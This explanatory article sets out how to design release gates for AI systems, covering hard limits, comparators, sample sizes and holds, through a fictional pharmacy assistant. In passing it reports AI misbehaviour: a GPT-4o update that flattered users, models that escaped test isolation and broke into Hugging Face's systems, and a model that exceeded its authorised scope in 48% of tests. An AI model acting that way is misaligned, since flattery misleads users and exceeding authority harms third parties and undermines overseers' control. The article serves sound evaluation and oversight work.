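# Release gates for AI systems: limits that cannot be offset, comparators, sample sizes, exceptions and expiry

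## What a release gate is and what it must state

A release gate is a rule that an organisation writes before it tests an AI system. It states what the tests must show before the system goes to users, who makes the decision, and when the approval expires. Software companies have long used "quality gates" of this kind, which stop a program from shipping if it fails its automatic tests. This is fairly simple with a conventional program, because the same input normally produces the same output. A language model's answers vary from run to run and depend heavily on context, so Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, considers ordinary software tests insufficient for releasing one. Testers get a failure rate, and someone has to decide the highest rate that is acceptable.

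In this fictional example, a pharmacy chain's assistant answers patients' questions about medicines in 200,000 conversations a month. Version A is live, and the developers want to replace it with version B. The chain has one non-negotiable requirement, that at most 0.1% of answers contain dangerous medical advice. Advice counts as dangerous if it could seriously injure a patient who followed it, such as recommending ibuprofen to someone who has just mentioned taking warfarin, a blood thinner. If one answer is counted per conversation, the limit allows 200 dangerous answers a month, which may already seem like a lot to a patient.

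This requirement is a hard gate, meaning that failing it blocks the release whatever the other results are. Clearer answers, for example, cannot justify releasing a more dangerous version B. Helpfulness, speed and cost are soft criteria, which the chain may trade against one another. It can accept a slower version B because patients find the answers clearer.

### How a new version reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual path for updates to ChatGPT. Developers run a candidate, a version they would like to release, through offline evaluations, which use stored questions and no real users. Internal experts spend time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", and safety evaluations test it for harmful answers. If the results look good, the company runs an A/B test before full release, giving the candidate to a small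 number of users and comparing them with users who keep the old version.

A group including researchers from Netflix, Spotify, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft describes much the same progression as an "evidence ladder" in *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026). Offline tests screen ideas, pilots and live experiments assess the promising ones, and longer comparisons measure lasting effects. The paper also describes a useful step between offline tests and live experiments, called shadow evaluation, in which both versions process the same live inputs but users see only the current version's response. Version B of the pharmacy assistant could answer thousands of real questions this way without any patient seeing its answers.

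A gate belongs before every step that exposes more people, including a small trial, which is easy to overlook because it feels like testing. If 1% of the pharmacy's conversations go to version B, it will handle 2,000 a month, and a system exactly at the limit would give dangerous advice in about two of them. That advice is just as dangerous to patients in a trial, so the gate on dangerous advice has to come before the trial and rest on offline tests, expert testing and shadow evaluation. OpenAI's sequence also puts safety checks before the A/B test. Evidence on helpfulness can wait for the trial because it depends on how real patients react, and a second gate is then needed between the trial and full release.

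*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often deploy their most advanced models to their own staff first, and lists gradual release and hosted access among the options for wider release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. As with the pharmacy trial, a developer that deploys internally first needs a gate before its employees start working with the model.

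### Measurement, limit, gate and decision

Suppose a test report for version B contains the measurement "95% accuracy". "At least 95%" is a limit, the number that the measured quantity may not cross. Neither requires anyone to act. The limit becomes part of a gate when a rule attaches a consequence to it. For example, if accuracy is below 95%, the chief pharmacist must keep version B from going to patients. The decision is what the chief pharmacist does on a particular day after seeing the results.

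*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems that similarly separates the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy. It treats that decision as an authorisation by a named authority, for a limited period and with conditions. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework empirically. The separation is still useful because organisations do confuse the three, as two cases show.

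The first comes from a public-sector machine-learning project that *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) examines. The project is a clear example of measuring many things without having a release gate. Its documents held 61 criteria, mostly functional checks and technical metrics, and only one recorded a judgment by experts in the field. Interviews revealed more criteria based on judgment, but nobody had formalised any of the 17 success criteria, so what decided acceptance went largely unrecorded. Some people used "production" to mean a model running in the lab, while others meant a model built into the platform of the state-owned company that would use it. The finding covers a single project, and only the documents and interviews that the researchers analysed.

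OpenAI's case had larger consequences. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out intended behaviour, discourages it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results, and it chose to launch. It began reversing the update four days after the rollout started, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

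At the time, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Its tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress, so a poor result on them had no fixed consequence, and neither did a tester's doubts. A gate would have stopped the launch only if it had required a result for sycophancy, because the missing result would then have been a reason to wait. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over problems like these, even when the evidence is only proxy measurements or qualitative signals.

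### The parts of a gate record

The gate record is the document where an organisation writes down all parts of a gate and, later, the results. A complete record has ten parts.

| Part | What the record contains | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The exact system and the behaviour it must show, in terms that a test can contradict | Testers measure what is easy to measure, and nobody can tell later which system the result concerned |
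| Decision owner | The named person or role who decides and answers for the decision | Each team assumes that another team has approved, and the release goes ahead by default |
| Comparator | What the system is measured against: the current version, people, no AI or a rival product | A respectable number hides a loss against what users already have |
| Limit | The number that the measured quantity may not cross | People settle what is good enough after they have seen the result |
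| Minimum sample | The fewest test cases that count as evidence | A short run of lucky answers passes |
| Slices | The languages, user groups or kinds of request that testers report separately | A good average covers up a failure in one group |
| Hard or soft | Whether other results can make up for a failure | Faster or more popular answers buy off a safety failure |
| Action on failure | What happens next and who does it, such as ending a trial or restoring the old version | Staff see the failure and leave the system running |
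| Exception route | Who may permit a release despite an unmet criterion, on what grounds and for how long | People go around the gate under pressure and leave no trace of it |
| Expiry triggers | The date, change or event that ends the validity of the result | People rely on last year's result for a system that has changed since |

The claim should describe the configured system and be specific enough to test. Srivastava insists on testing the configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards. The pharmacy could keep the same language model and still change the risk to patients by connecting a different medicines database. One of Srivastava's examples of a claim, for an agent that handles refunds, is that a check on the server rejects refunds over the limit whatever the model writes. A tester can try to get an excessive refund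 past that check, whereas "the agent handles refunds responsibly" is too vague to test.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should design the collection of evidence together with the claims it will have to support. If nobody records from the start how many people a system reaches and under what conditions, those data may be impossible to recover later. If the pharmacy wants to know the rate of dangerous advice among patients over 75, it has to arrange a lawful way to record age before the first conversation.

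Most measures should not be hard gates. Chou and colleagues want each metric to have a clear role in decisions. Their example is a test on one debugging task, which can help developers repair a coding agent, but whether a weakness it reveals should block a release depends on how often users meet that weakness and how serious the consequences are. Rare but damaging failures might be enough to block a launch even when average quality improves. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes the same practice in high-stakes deployments, where failing a single critical check is often enough to block a release.

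*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a software gate that makes this distinction. An Italian consulting firm uses it for systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. Each measure has one of three modes: "observe" for information only, "review" to send a failure to a person, and "block" to stop the release. Critical failures on a fixed list, such as leaked personal data, block the release even if someone has set the measure to "observe" by mistake.

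Checking a working gate against the ten parts quickly reveals gaps. Maiorano's gate for a marketing assistant has five explicit limits, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%, and a defined action for each outcome. It also sorts its test questions into four kinds, from everyday requests to deliberate attacks. But its decision rule sets no minimum number of test cases. It only compares the five results with their limits, so two diagnostic runs with 13 test cases each came out as "PROMOTE", the same decision as for runs with 133.

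### Release, hold and block

A gate has three possible outcomes: release, block and hold. A system is released if adequate evidence shows that it is within every hard limit and if the decision owner accepts the results on the soft criteria. It is blocked if adequate evidence shows that it crosses a hard limit. If the evidence is missing or insufficient to decide, the system is held and not released.

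A gate must hold the release when evidence is missing, because if an untested requirement counted as passed, the easiest way through would be to skip the test. Counting it as failed is safer, but the record would then suggest a fault that nobody had observed, and developers would go looking for it. For this reason, Zeloni and colleagues separate "measured as bad" from "not measured". Their gate has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. A single case without any result prevents the whole run from passing automatically.

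Insufficient evidence is harder to spot because the test results can look good. Suppose testers put 500 questions to version B and find no dangerous answers. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%, six times the pharmacy's limit, so the right outcome is "hold".

Evidence can also be missing from a record that has a number in every field. Many organisations use a second language model to grade the first one's answers. Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two such graders could pick out, from 1,200 sample answers, the ones that the source documents did not support. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a low-cost model, gpt-4.1-nano, reached only 0.603, even though it made no formatting errors and gave plausible explanations throughout. A stronger model, gpt-4o, reached 0.783 overall but only 0.62 on legal contracts. A gate should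 therefore return a hold, whatever the scores, if it relies on a grader that nobody has checked against human judgments in the field where it is used.

Maiorano's gate uses "HOLD" differently, for a measure that misses its limit but is still at least 70% of it. Engineers then investigate by hand. A build that passed 67% of its safety tests could therefore get the same "HOLD" verdict as one that passed 94%. In the terms used here, both are blocks if the evidence is adequate, because a hard limit applies even to near misses.

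Holding the new version keeps version A in service, and the delay harms patients if version A is the more dangerous of the two. A cautious gate also stops candidates that have nothing wrong with them. Zeloni and colleagues simulated candidates exactly as good as the version they would replace. Under the stricter setting of their gate, between 24% and 49% of these candidates were sent to review or blocked, with higher shares on the smaller test sets. The record of a hold should therefore state what evidence is missing, who will get it, and when the decision owner will look again.

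### "Safety score above 90"

Suppose the pharmacy's first draft of a gate for version B reads only "safety score above 90". This gate is close to useless, although it looks strict. If the score is the percentage of test answers that reviewers judge safe, a result just over 90 allows almost one unsafe answer in ten. In 200,000 conversations a month, that is nearly 20,000 unsafe answers, about a hundred times what the hard gate permits. If the score is an average of marks from 0 to 100, it may also hide dangerous answers, since 950 answers with 97 points and 50 dangerous ones with none average about 92. And if the score combines safety with politeness and tone, high marks for the other two can offset a dangerous dose.

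The draft has only one of the ten parts, a limit, and the quantity it limits is undefined. It does not identify the system or define an unsafe answer. It has no comparator, so version B could pass even if version A had scored 97 on the same questions. It also has no sample requirements, so the testers could ask only 40 questions, all in English and all about headaches. If the result is 89 in the week of the planned launch, nobody has the authority under the draft to stop version B, and the product team has no proper way to ask for an exception. If the result is 93, the pass never expires, even if the developers later swap the underlying model.

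A better draft begins with a claim that testers can prove wrong: version B gives dangerous medical advice in at most 0.1% of its answers to patients' questions when it runs with the prompts, medicines database and filters that patients will use. It then names the person who keeps version B from patients until the evidence supports that claim.

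## Deciding which requirements nothing else can offset

The pharmacy chain made dangerous advice a hard gate. It could instead have used a weighted aggregate, which multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products into one score. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chain rates both versions from 0 to 100 on helpfulness, speed and safety, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and releases version B if its total is higher than version A's. Version B is 6 points more helpful, 5 points faster and 4 points less safe. Its total is therefore higher by 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.8 points, so the chain releases the less safe version.

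The weights determine how much a gain in one score can offset a loss in another. A point of helpfulness adds 0.5 to the total and a lost point of safety subtracts 0.3, so one point of helpfulness offsets the loss of 1.67 points of safety. Whoever gave safety a weight of 0.3 probably just meant that it was fairly important, and may never have considered this trade-off.

The gain in helpfulness needed to offset a loss in safety also depends on how the scores are scaled. If the safety score is the percentage of answers that are not dangerous, a rise in dangerous answers from 0.1% to 1% lowers it by only 0.9 points. That is 1,800 more dangerous answers a month, yet the total score falls by just 0.27 points, and a 0.54-point gain in helpfulness makes up for it. Weighting safety more heavily doesn't fix this. With weights of 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, the gain needed would be 8.1 points,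 which a good update might well deliver.

A weighted sum is only one way to combine results. The table shows four rules applied to a version that scores 95 on helpfulness, 95 on speed and 40 on safety, and then to the same version with helpfulness and speed raised to 100. All three measures have equal weight.

| Rule | 95, 95 and 40 | 100, 100 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) | 71.2 | 73.7 |
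| Minimum | 40 | 40 |
| Gate that requires at least 90 on safety | Blocked | Blocked |

The mean and the geometric mean are both compensatory, meaning that better results elsewhere can raise the overall score even if safety has not improved. The geometric mean only requires larger gains elsewhere to offset a low safety score. With a pass mark of 65, a version with perfect scores on the other two measures would pass on the mean even if its safety score were zero. On the geometric mean, it would need a safety score of about 27.5, which is still very poor.

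The minimum and the gate are non-compensatory because no change in helpfulness or speed alters the outcome. But the minimum requires every measure to be on the same scale, and it treats a speed score of 40 as just as bad as a safety score of 40. A gate lets the chain state its limit in natural units, such as 0.1% of answers, and choose which measures can block a release.

### Where the distinction comes from

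The distinction comes from decision analysis, which studies choices between options that serve several goals at once. Decision analysts call a weighted sum of this kind an additive value function. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for using one in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). With three or more goals, the main condition is that how much of one goal a person would give up for another does not depend on how well the option does on the remaining goals.

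Medical advice breaks that condition. The pharmacy would normally accept a slower answer to get a clearer one. But if the advice is dangerous, making it clearer makes it worse, because the patient is more likely to understand and follow it. A fixed weight for clarity therefore can't be right in both cases.

In the 1960s, Bernard Roy began developing a different approach in France, the ELECTRE methods, which compare options in pairs. Option B "outranks" option A if the criteria on which B is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, and B is not worse on any single criterion by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold. In the pharmacy example, helpfulness and speed carry 0.7 of the weight, which may well be enough. But if the veto threshold for safety is 3 points, version B's loss of 4 points prevents it from outranking version A, however large its lead on helpfulness.

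A veto threshold limits how much worse one option can be than another, while the pharmacy's hard gate sets a fixed limit regardless of how version A performs. A version can therefore pass one and fail the other. If version A gives dangerous advice in 0.01% of answers and version B in 0.09%, version B passes the fixed limit even though it gives dangerous advice nine times as often.

Designers of indices that rank countries have faced the same choice. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced the arithmetic mean in its Human Development Index with a geometric mean, so that high income could no longer offset poor health or schooling point for point. To build a fully non-compensatory index, designers compare countries in pairs, count the indicators on which each one leads, and ignore the size of the lead.

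### Two decisions at OpenAI

Organisations can let one result offset another without writing down a weight. OpenAI did so with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the same thing had probably already happened during training. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate the model's responses, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

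OpenAI then let favourable user data outweigh the expert testers' doubts when it decided to launch. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These were poor grounds for overriding a concern about the model's manner, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI acknowledges. The model's flattery may have raised the score that outweighed the doubts about it. In such a case, a compensatory rule not only gives the failure too little weight but also counts part of it as a benefit.

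On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, CBS News quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. However, it had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. This makes sense because an agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles will finish more tasks, but it will also be more likely to go around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, also said that the model had become more persistent and that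 OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI was better placed to judge this failure than it had been with sycophancy, because it had a test for it. Over the summer, models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model will go beyond its intended scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-6.1 would therefore have followed a version with a perfect result on that test.

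The public statements don't establish that OpenAI applied a hard gate to GPT-6.1, since they give neither a limit nor a failure rate. "The bar" sounds like a fixed requirement, but "trade-off" sounds like weighing, and OpenAI may have judged only that this particular loss was too large. The timing may also have mattered. The announcement came days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites, and a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. The case does show that a developer can refuse such a trade-off and withstand the consequences. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later.

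### Hard blocks and floors in recent proposals

Several papers from 2026 write the refusal to compensate into a release rule. The plainest version is in *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), which deals with releases of AI agents that consist of several files. Each hard gate g has the value 1 if the release passes it and 0 if it fails, q is a quality score, and θ is the lowest acceptable quality:

Accept = (g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 1 and … and gₙ = 1) and (q ≥ θ)

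Quality counts only after the release has passed every gate. A missing piece of evidence or an invalid signature stops the release, even if it scores very well on every optional measure. A separate validator recomputes the decision from the records without using the scoring code of the program that assembles the release.

Another design, used in *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), requires a system to reach a threshold on its average score and a minimum score on every dimension of quality. Komarla and Szymanski applied it to a legal-aid system that drafts reports on racial disparities in sentencing for use in California courts. A language model graded 30 reports on nine dimensions and gave them an average of 0.92 out of 1. Two dimensions scored much lower, with 0.74 for comparing statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limitations of the data. A minimum of 0.80 on every dimension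 would have stopped the release despite the high average.

The same case shows that a heavier weight may achieve little. Comparing methods had also been the weakest dimension in the previous round, so Komarla and Szymanski gave it five times the weight of any other when choosing the underlying model. They also revised the instructions and reference material for the weakest dimensions. The grader's score rose only from 0.69 to 0.74, and the score from human experts fell slightly.

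Komarla and Szymanski did not release the system, but this was not because it missed a floor, since they had set none in advance. They acknowledge this and treat it as a finding. The scores were also unreliable. Three experts graded the reports as well, and their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the limitations of the data, the experts gave an average of 0.96 and the language model gave 0.75, so whether that dimension passed a floor of 0.80 would have depended on who graded it.

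*ARC* (2026) gives an example, with illustrative rather than measured scores, of a robot that operates near residents. Its weighted mean is 857, helped by a score of 920 for safety, which counts double. But it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the floor of 750. It therefore gets conditional approval and has to work under closer supervision until there is evidence that it handles such situations reliably. This is less strict than a block and makes sense only if the supervision prevents the harm.

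A hard block can also be a cap on the total score, but it blocks release only if the cap is below the pass mark. *ROBOGATE* (2026) gives a robot's control program up to 100 points, 25 of them for avoiding collisions. A single collision loses all 25, which the paper describes as zero tolerance. But a program that collides can still score 75, so with a pass mark of 70 it could go into use. Further collisions don't lower the score any more.

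*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) rates an agent by the geometric mean of four scores, for its behaviour, the instructions and materials it works with, compliance, and governance. If the agent triggers a hard block, for instance through a critical safety failure or a prohibited use, its final score cannot exceed 64, one point below the threshold for any approval. The report also shows the uncapped score, so developers can see their progress in fixing other faults even if the capped score stays at 64.

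Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations, which combined three language models, two levels of set-up quality, and two fields, healthcare and finance. He computed each score from 25 conversation turns and used 10 different turns to decide whether the configuration passed. In pairs of one passing and one failing configuration, the passing one had the higher score 98% of the time, counting a tie as half. The hard block did not contribute to this result. The published table shows that all six blocked configurations scored below 57 before the cap, so a cap of 64 changed none of their scores. The behaviour score alone also separates the four passes from the eight failures perfectly, although the paper reports only 0.80 for it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the index, which is another reason to want an independent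 test.

One row of that table supports floors more strongly than the headline result does. A healthcare agent built on the weakest model scored 52 for behaviour and 92 or 93 on everything else. Its geometric mean was 80, it triggered no hard block, and the index rated it "ready with caveats". It then failed the second test. In a larger run of deliberately difficult questions, agents with this model and the better set-up failed in 52% of turns. A floor of 60 for behaviour would have stopped this agent and a similar one in finance without stopping any configuration that passed, although a good floor is easy to pick after seeing the results.

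The gates already in use provide little more evidence. Maiorano had 38 test runs of a marketing assistant, and the gate rejected two of them. Both had completed 100% of their tasks but cited sources in only 50% of the cases that needed them. The plain average of their four percentage measures is about 87, so an averaging rule with a limit of 80 would have passed both. Maiorano also found that both would have passed without the limit on citations, while removing the limit on safety changed no decision. This supports having separate limits, but it rests on two rejections, in the first two runs of a single system, and the gate's own verdict defined which builds counted as severe failures. Zeloni and colleagues ran a much larger simulation, but it tested the statistical comparison between versions, not their fixed list of blocking failures.

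No study in this literature has compared hard gates with weighted scores on real releases and then followed what happened to users. Staff assessment has a similar gap. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure whether employees use generative AI competently, proposes non-compensatory rules, under which a good knowledge score could not make up for giving an AI system permission to change files during a read-only task. None of the studies it reviews had compared such rules with weighted totals for placing employees.

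*How often do "reasonable" scoring rules approve unsafe clinical AI?* (2026), a self-published simulation, reports that the advantage of gates shrinks in its artificial data when unsafe systems are bad at everything. The idea is worth testing and plausible, because a system with poor results throughout also has a poor average. But the parameters are illustrative, so the simulation can't show how large the advantage would be in practice. For now, the case for hard gates rests mainly on the arithmetic and on the kind of harm involved.

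### When a requirement should be hard

A requirement needs a hard gate if failing it causes serious, irreversible harm. Trading one result against another makes sense if a later gain can make up for the loss. For example, a faster assistant next month may satisfy a patient who waited ten seconds too long for an answer today. Neither a better version nor a rollback can undo the harm to a patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin and bleeds internally. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, but that could not undo any decisions users had already made with the model's encouragement.

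Another reason is that the harm may fall on people who gain nothing from the system. A weighted score adds gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. That is roughly true when the same patients get slower but clearer answers, and they can judge for themselves whether the change is worth it. It is not true when a child receives the wrong dose because a parent followed the assistant's advice, or when the harm falls on Hugging Face, which gained nothing from the test that led to the break-in. These people have not agreed to the exchange, and usually nobody has asked them.

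The law may also determine which requirements can't be offset. If it forbids an act, good results elsewhere don't make the act legal, so the gate should not count them as compensation. The pharmacy chain's assistant currently answers questions without access to patient records. If the chain gave it access, revealing one patient's prescriptions to another could breach privacy law, and the chain would need a second hard gate.

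Any one of these reasons can be enough if the harm is serious. In the pharmacy's case, none applies to tone, speed or cost, so they remain soft. The chain doesn't need a separate hard gate for clarity either. A muddled answer about a dose can injure someone, but an answer that misleads a patient into a serious overdose already counts as dangerous advice.

A hard requirement also needs a reliable measurement. Zeloni and colleagues want a language-model grader checked on at least 100 labelled cases, including plenty of both good and bad answers, before it may block a release. Until then, a poor score only sends the case to a person. If the pharmacy's grader were unreliable, the ban on dangerous advice would remain a hard requirement, and pharmacists would have to grade the answers themselves.

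Hard gates are not enough on their own, because a useless system can pass them. If version B replied to every question with "please ask a pharmacist", it would give no dangerous advice. An agent that gives up immediately never exceeds its authority, which is why OpenAI measures laziness alongside scope. The quality threshold in *Beyond Object Validation* is meant to stop useless systems from passing, and the pharmacy needs something similar for helpfulness.

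### What hard gates cost

Economists may object that under a hard gate, no benefit, however large, can make up for exceeding the limit. Suppose version B gives dangerous advice in 0.11% of answers, which is 20 more dangerous answers a month than the limit allows, but recognises 100 more medical emergencies. The gate would block it even if it recognised 1,000 more. Few people would defend that in any other part of medicine, where doctors accept serious side effects for a large enough benefit.

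Part of the answer is that the chain already made a trade when it set the limit at 0.1% rather than zero, because it accepted some dangerous answers in order to have an assistant at all. The gate only requires the chain to make that trade before the tests, when nobody knows whether version B will meet the limit and nobody is trying to save a launch. The missed emergencies also suggest that the chain has defined its measure badly. If they lead to the same kinds of injury as dangerous advice, the chain should count both in one measure of serious harm, and version B would then have the better result.

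The objection still has some force, because no one can foresee every benefit and a gate sometimes blocks a version that a reasonable person would release. Such cases call for a formal exception from someone with the authority to grant one, rather than a weighting that automatically lets benefits offset the limit. The gate also gives no credit for improvement within the limit, so versions with dangerous advice in 0.09% and 0.01% of answers both pass. The chain should therefore also include safety among the soft criteria, so that the safer version can get credit for the difference.

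A fixed limit can also separate versions that are almost equally safe. If the limit is 0.1% and there are 200,000 conversations a month, a version with a rate of 0.099% gives 198 dangerous answers and is released, while one with a rate of 0.101% gives 202 and is not. A test can rarely tell the two apart. Weighted scores have the same problem because they also need a pass mark. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses a composite score, and a hypothetical system that cleared its threshold would have failed if each rating had been slightly more than 0.035 lower. The real incidents failed by a much wider margin, since even the best of them would have needed its ratings to rise by 0.215 to reach the threshold. A change of grader is therefore more likely to reverse a narrow pass than a clear failure.

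A near-miss is therefore a good reason to collect more evidence, or to release version B only for questions on which it clearly meets the limit, but not to waive the limit. If everyone knows that 0.11% is close enough, it becomes the new limit, and people will then argue for accepting 0.12%.

The most practical objection to having many gates that nothing can offset is that every test sometimes fails a good system by chance, and the chance of at least one such failure grows with the number of gates. If each of 20 gates fails a good system 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the system passes them all with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, and is blocked the other 64% of the time. If several gates use the same test set, their errors tend to occur together, which usually makes blocking less likely, but the figure remains far above 5% unless the errors overlap almost completely.

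| Number of hard gates | Chance of wrongly blocking a good system, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |

To keep the total chance of blocking a good system at 5% with 20 gates, each gate could wrongly fail it only about 0.26% of the time. That takes many more test cases unless the limits are loosened, so it is usually easier to have fewer hard gates. A team that adds one after every embarrassing incident will eventually block most of its good releases, and its staff will learn to treat a failed gate as bad luck.

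They may then run the test again, which is the worst response. A dangerous system with a 5% chance of passing any single run has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten runs.

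## Setting the limit and choosing the comparator

The pharmacy chain still has to justify its limit of 0.1%. Deriving the limit from the harm it is prepared to tolerate is better than copying a competitor's number or picking a round one.

### From tolerable harm to a limit

Suppose the chain's medical board decides that the assistant may cause at most one serious injury a month. It expects one in 20 of the dangerous answers that reach patients to injure somebody, since many patients will ignore the advice or ask someone else. On these invented figures, 20 dangerous answers a month may reach patients. If a pharmacist reads every answer before it goes out and stops 90% of the dangerous ones, the assistant may produce 200. With 200,000 conversations a month, that is 0.1%:

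limit = tolerable injuries ÷ (conversations × share of dangerous answers that the check misses × share of those that injure someone)

limit = 1 ÷ (200,000 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.001, or 0.1%

A board that accepts this limit also accepts one serious injury a month, even if it is reluctant to write that figure down. The gate record should state the figure and the monthly number of conversations it assumes. If patients start 400,000 conversations a month, the same 0.1% limit allows 400 dangerous answers and two serious injuries.

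The assistant's limit depends on how well the pharmacist's check works. If the check stops only 80% of dangerous answers, 40 reach patients, and the limit would have to fall to 0.05% to bring the number back to 20. There are good reasons to doubt that the check stops 90%. At the limit, only one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, so a pharmacist may read for hours without finding one and stop looking closely. At 30 seconds per answer, the reading takes almost 1,700 hours a month, or about ten full-time pharmacists, who will soon face pressure to read faster. Version B may also make mistakes that pharmacists have not learned to spot.

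The pharmacists' check therefore needs its own gate. Testers can mix known dangerous answers in with the normal ones without telling the pharmacists, while the software blocks the planted answers from reaching patients. If the pharmacists stop fewer than 90% of them, version B stays out of service or gets a stricter limit. The planted answers should resemble version B's actual mistakes, because a pharmacist who catches every tenfold overdose may still miss a fluent answer that omits an interaction between two medicines.

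The calculation is also easy to manipulate. Anyone who wants a looser limit can double it to 0.2% by assuming that the check stops 95% of dangerous answers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that fixing the acceptable risk before the tests strengthens a company's incentive to produce a low risk estimate. The chain should therefore fix the assumptions along with the limit, and record the evidence for each.

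Older industries have set such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

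The pharmacy could use the same arrangement, blocking any version above 0.1% and requiring its developers to fix whatever they reasonably can in a version between 0.01% and 0.1%. That would give the developers a reason to improve a version that already passes.

### Risk, capability and test scores

The pharmacy's calculation contains two possible limits, one injury a month and dangerous advice in 0.1% of answers. The chain cares about the injuries, but it can't count them before release and may never hear about some of them afterwards. Testers can count dangerous answers before release. A multiple-choice pharmacy exam would be even easier to run, but a good score is weak evidence of what the assistant would tell a worried patient who forgets to mention warfarin.

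Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, face the same choice with much larger harms. A limit on risk caps how likely a harm of a given size may be. For example, Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. A limit on capability specifies an ability that requires the developer to add safeguards, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A limit on a proxy is a score on a test meant to indicate the capability.

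Koessler and colleagues consider limits on risk the most principled, because they address harm to society directly and let a company treat different dangers consistently. A company that limits only capability might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a release, so they recommend a compromise. The company first defines the risk it will accept, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and sets the capability limit at the point where the risk would become too high without further safeguards. The company then bases its release decisions mainly on the capability limit.

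Researchers found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a limit too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now says that the company estimates both severity and probability for several kinds of risk, but its levels still describe capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that capability limits are the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks.

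The next step uses proxies for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores the company sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Experts can then investigate further, for example with laboratory studies. A low score on a hard, well-designed test can help rule out a capability. But answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than getting a beginner through it, so a high score does not prove that the model would help anyone in practice. A proxy limit therefore works best as a trigger for further investigation. A developer that uses one to clear a model needs evidence that models scoring below it lack the capability.

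### What to measure against

A limit can also be relative, and the choice of comparator can reverse the result. Suppose again that version A gives dangerous advice in 0.01% of answers and version B in 0.09%. The other rates in the table are invented too.

| Comparator | Rate of dangerous advice | Result for version B at 0.09% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 0.1% | Passes |
| Current version | 0.01% | Fails |
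| Pharmacists answering the same questions | 0.05% | Fails |
| No assistant, so patients search the web | 0.5% | Passes |
| A rival chain's assistant | 0.2% | Passes |

The comparator has to be named in the record before the test, because a product team that can choose one afterward can nearly always find one that version B beats.

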